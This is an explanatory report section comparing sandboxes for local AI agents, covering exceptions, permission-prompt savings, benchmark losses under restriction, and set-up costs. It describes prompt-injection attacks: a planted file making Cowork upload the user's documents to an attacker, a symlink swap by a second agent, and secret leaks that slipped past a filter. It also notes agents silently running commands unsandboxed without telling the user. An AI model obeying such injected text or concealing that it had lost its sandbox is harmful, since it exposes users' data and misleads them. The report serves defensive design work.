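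In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) compared five micro-VM sandboxes for Macs on 23 everyday abilities. Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel each had 19 of them, and the other three had 12. Only SideKernel let the user paste an image into the agent's session or copy text out of it. None of the five notified programs inside the sandbox when a file changed on the Mac. Tools that rebuild a program after every edit rely on these notifications. Prasakis isn't a neutral judge of SideKernel, but fixed the success criteria in advance and counted only documented features.

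Most products have an exception for the work they would otherwise block. The exceptions bring back some of the risk:

| Task | Why it fails | Exception | What the exception exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a package | The network is off | The user allows the package's host | The host may also accept uploads |
| Using a local MCP server | It needs a database or key files outside | The server runs outside the sandbox | The server has the user's full access |
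| Viewing a website the agent has built | The sandbox's ports are closed | The sandbox forwards the port | A malicious program can offer a service to the user's computer |
| Dropping in another file | Only the shared folder is visible | SideKernel copies the file after the user approves | The agent can read that file |
| Using a signed-in service | The sandbox has no login | A proxy outside adds the key | The agent can use the service without seeing the key |
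| Testing a native Mac app | The micro-VM runs Linux | The developer uses Seatbelt instead | The host's kernel |

Running containers inside a sandbox is another common problem, because container software needs privileges that a sandbox usually removes. Docker Sandboxes avoids this by giving each agent a private copy of the container software. VirtusLab compared local tools and found that the need to run containers or a browser often matters more in choosing a tool than the strength of its isolation.

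An agent's own sandbox can also stop working inside a container. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* warns that some agents then run commands without a sandbox and don't tell the user. Some process sandboxes also block local models from using the graphics processor.

Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's whole agent program in a virtual machine, so Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent program outside so that it could still respond and help find the fault, but kept running the agent's commands inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them had to reach databases on the user's computer.

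Cowork's sandbox also had an exception for connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's proxy now rejects every key except the one issued for the current session.

Asking the user for an exception can create a vulnerability. Zed describes an attack in which the user approves write access to a harmless folder, and a second agent replaces the folder with a link to the user's home folder before the command starts. Zed's sandbox detects the switch and blocks the command.

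### Fewer interruptions

Anthropic first reported its figure of 84% fewer permission prompts in *Beyond permission prompts*, based on internal use of Claude Code. It didn't publish the number of prompts before and after, or the mix of tasks. Much of the reduction follows from the rule that sandboxed commands run without a prompt.

In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Most of the remaining stops are requests for internet access. The Cursor figure counts stops and the Claude Code figure counts prompts, so comparing them doesn't show that Claude Code's sandbox works better.

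A sandbox can save far more time by reducing approval prompts than it adds in delay. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide, even with the least detailed screen. At that speed, approving all 300 calls in the earlier example would take 82 minutes. Removing 84% of the prompts would save 68 of those minutes, while the sandbox would add less than one minute. People who approve prompts without reading them would save less time, but they also get little protection from the prompts.

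Neither company has published how much longer its agents run unattended, or how much more work they finish. Anthropic reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users and interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to prefer watching for trouble to approving each step, but they can't watch if they leave the room.

Willison considers approving every action "a terrible way to work" and thinks a sandbox is especially important for local models.

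### The same agent with and without limits

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested the critics' argument most directly in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts at each task. The agents first worked with full administrator rights and an open network, and then as an ordinary user. Under the strictest policy, they could also reach only a short list of hosts and write to only a few folders.

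For two of the models, the researchers tried two agent programs:

| Model and agent program | Tasks completed, no limits | As an ordinary user | Strictest policy | Change in cost under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Grok 4.5 with Codex | 76.8% | 65.5% | 62.9% | +98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
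| GPT-5.6 Luna with Grok Build | 34.5% | 27.3% | 25.5% | −20% |

In the main comparison, all 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy. Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points. Much of the drop in the table came from removing administrator rights, which an agent that reads invoices never needs. Terminal-Bench includes jobs such as setting up a web server, so these results apply more to system administration than to office work.

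Seven of the 89 tasks had no solution that the strictest policy allowed, so they can explain at most 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss. The other 82 tasks were still possible, but for 32 of them the benchmark's standard solution no longer worked and the researchers had to write another. The agents often failed to find an alternative, and usually ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer instead of stopping early.

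Repeated attempts could slow a local agent much more than the sandbox itself does. If its running time grew in proportion to the costs in the main comparison, a 100-minute task would take between 116 minutes and almost four and a half hours. Pham and colleagues built software to stop runs that are likely to fail. It cut wasted energy by 15% to 20% in their tests, but they didn't test it on agents whose commands a policy had blocked.

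Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so each agent learned of them only when its commands failed. That probably makes the losses larger than they would be in a well-designed product. Betts and colleagues noticed that Cursor's agents kept repeating blocked commands, so they added the limit responsible to the error messages and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for permission. The agents then recovered more often and did significantly better on Cursor's internal benchmark, though Cursor hasn't published the scores.

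A clear message can't help if the task requires an action that the policy forbids. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as uploading a status report while hidden instructions told them to include a secret. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but the agents completed only 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another.

The researchers then added a program outside the sandbox that sent approved requests for the agent. This made uploads work again, but it also allowed secrets to be stolen again. Blocking any message that contained a complete line from the secret file didn't break any legitimate tasks, but two attacks got past it by sending the secret value without its preceding label.

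A filter on the bookkeeper's outgoing mail could miss copied invoice details in the same way, which is another reason to prefer a broker that writes only to the owner.

### The costs of the four approaches

| | Asking permission | Restricting commands | Separate desktop or virtual machine | Narrow operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Any the user can open, after approval | Those the policy lists | Those the user shares or copies | Those an operation covers |
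| Commands | Any, after approval | Any that work within the limits | Any that run there | Usually none |
| Windows | Any app the user allows | Usually none | The programs installed there | None, or one through a wrapper |
| Accounts | Any signed-in account, after approval | Those on permitted hosts | Those signed in there | Only the actions offered |
| Delay | The user's time for each prompt | 50 to 164 ms per command in Unsloth | About 100 ms to tens of seconds at the start | Small for a fixed check, larger for designs such as CaMeL, which also complete fewer tasks |
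| Set-up | Almost none | A list of folders and hosts | Programs, files and logins | Code for each operation |
| What remains exposed | Everything, if the user approves the wrong action | Readable files, through any permitted host | Everything the user connects | Wrong values, and misuse of the permitted actions |

Set-up seems to put people off sandboxing more than speed does. In Prasakis's informal survey of 80 people, 68 used coding agents, and only 26 of those ran them in a sandbox. Of the 33 who had ever used one, eight complained about setting everything up from scratch and four about slowness. Of the 35 who never had, 21 hadn't considered it, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. A third of the agent users worked in security, so sandboxing is probably less common among people in general.

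Ready-made products are reducing this work. INNOQ (2026) recommends Docker Sandboxes over an isolated environment that a colleague built by hand, which worked but took time to set up. Prime Radiant's simplest prototype takes two commands to start. Both are for coding agents, though, and neither can run the bookkeeper's Windows accounting program.

The process sandbox delays her by less than a minute a month, and its list of folders can stay the same. The virtual machine takes more time because it has to be set up. If set-up takes three hours and she uses the machine every month for a year, that averages 15 minutes a month. If she wanted help with a different program each day, she would have to repeat much of that preparation, and the critics' objection would be much stronger.
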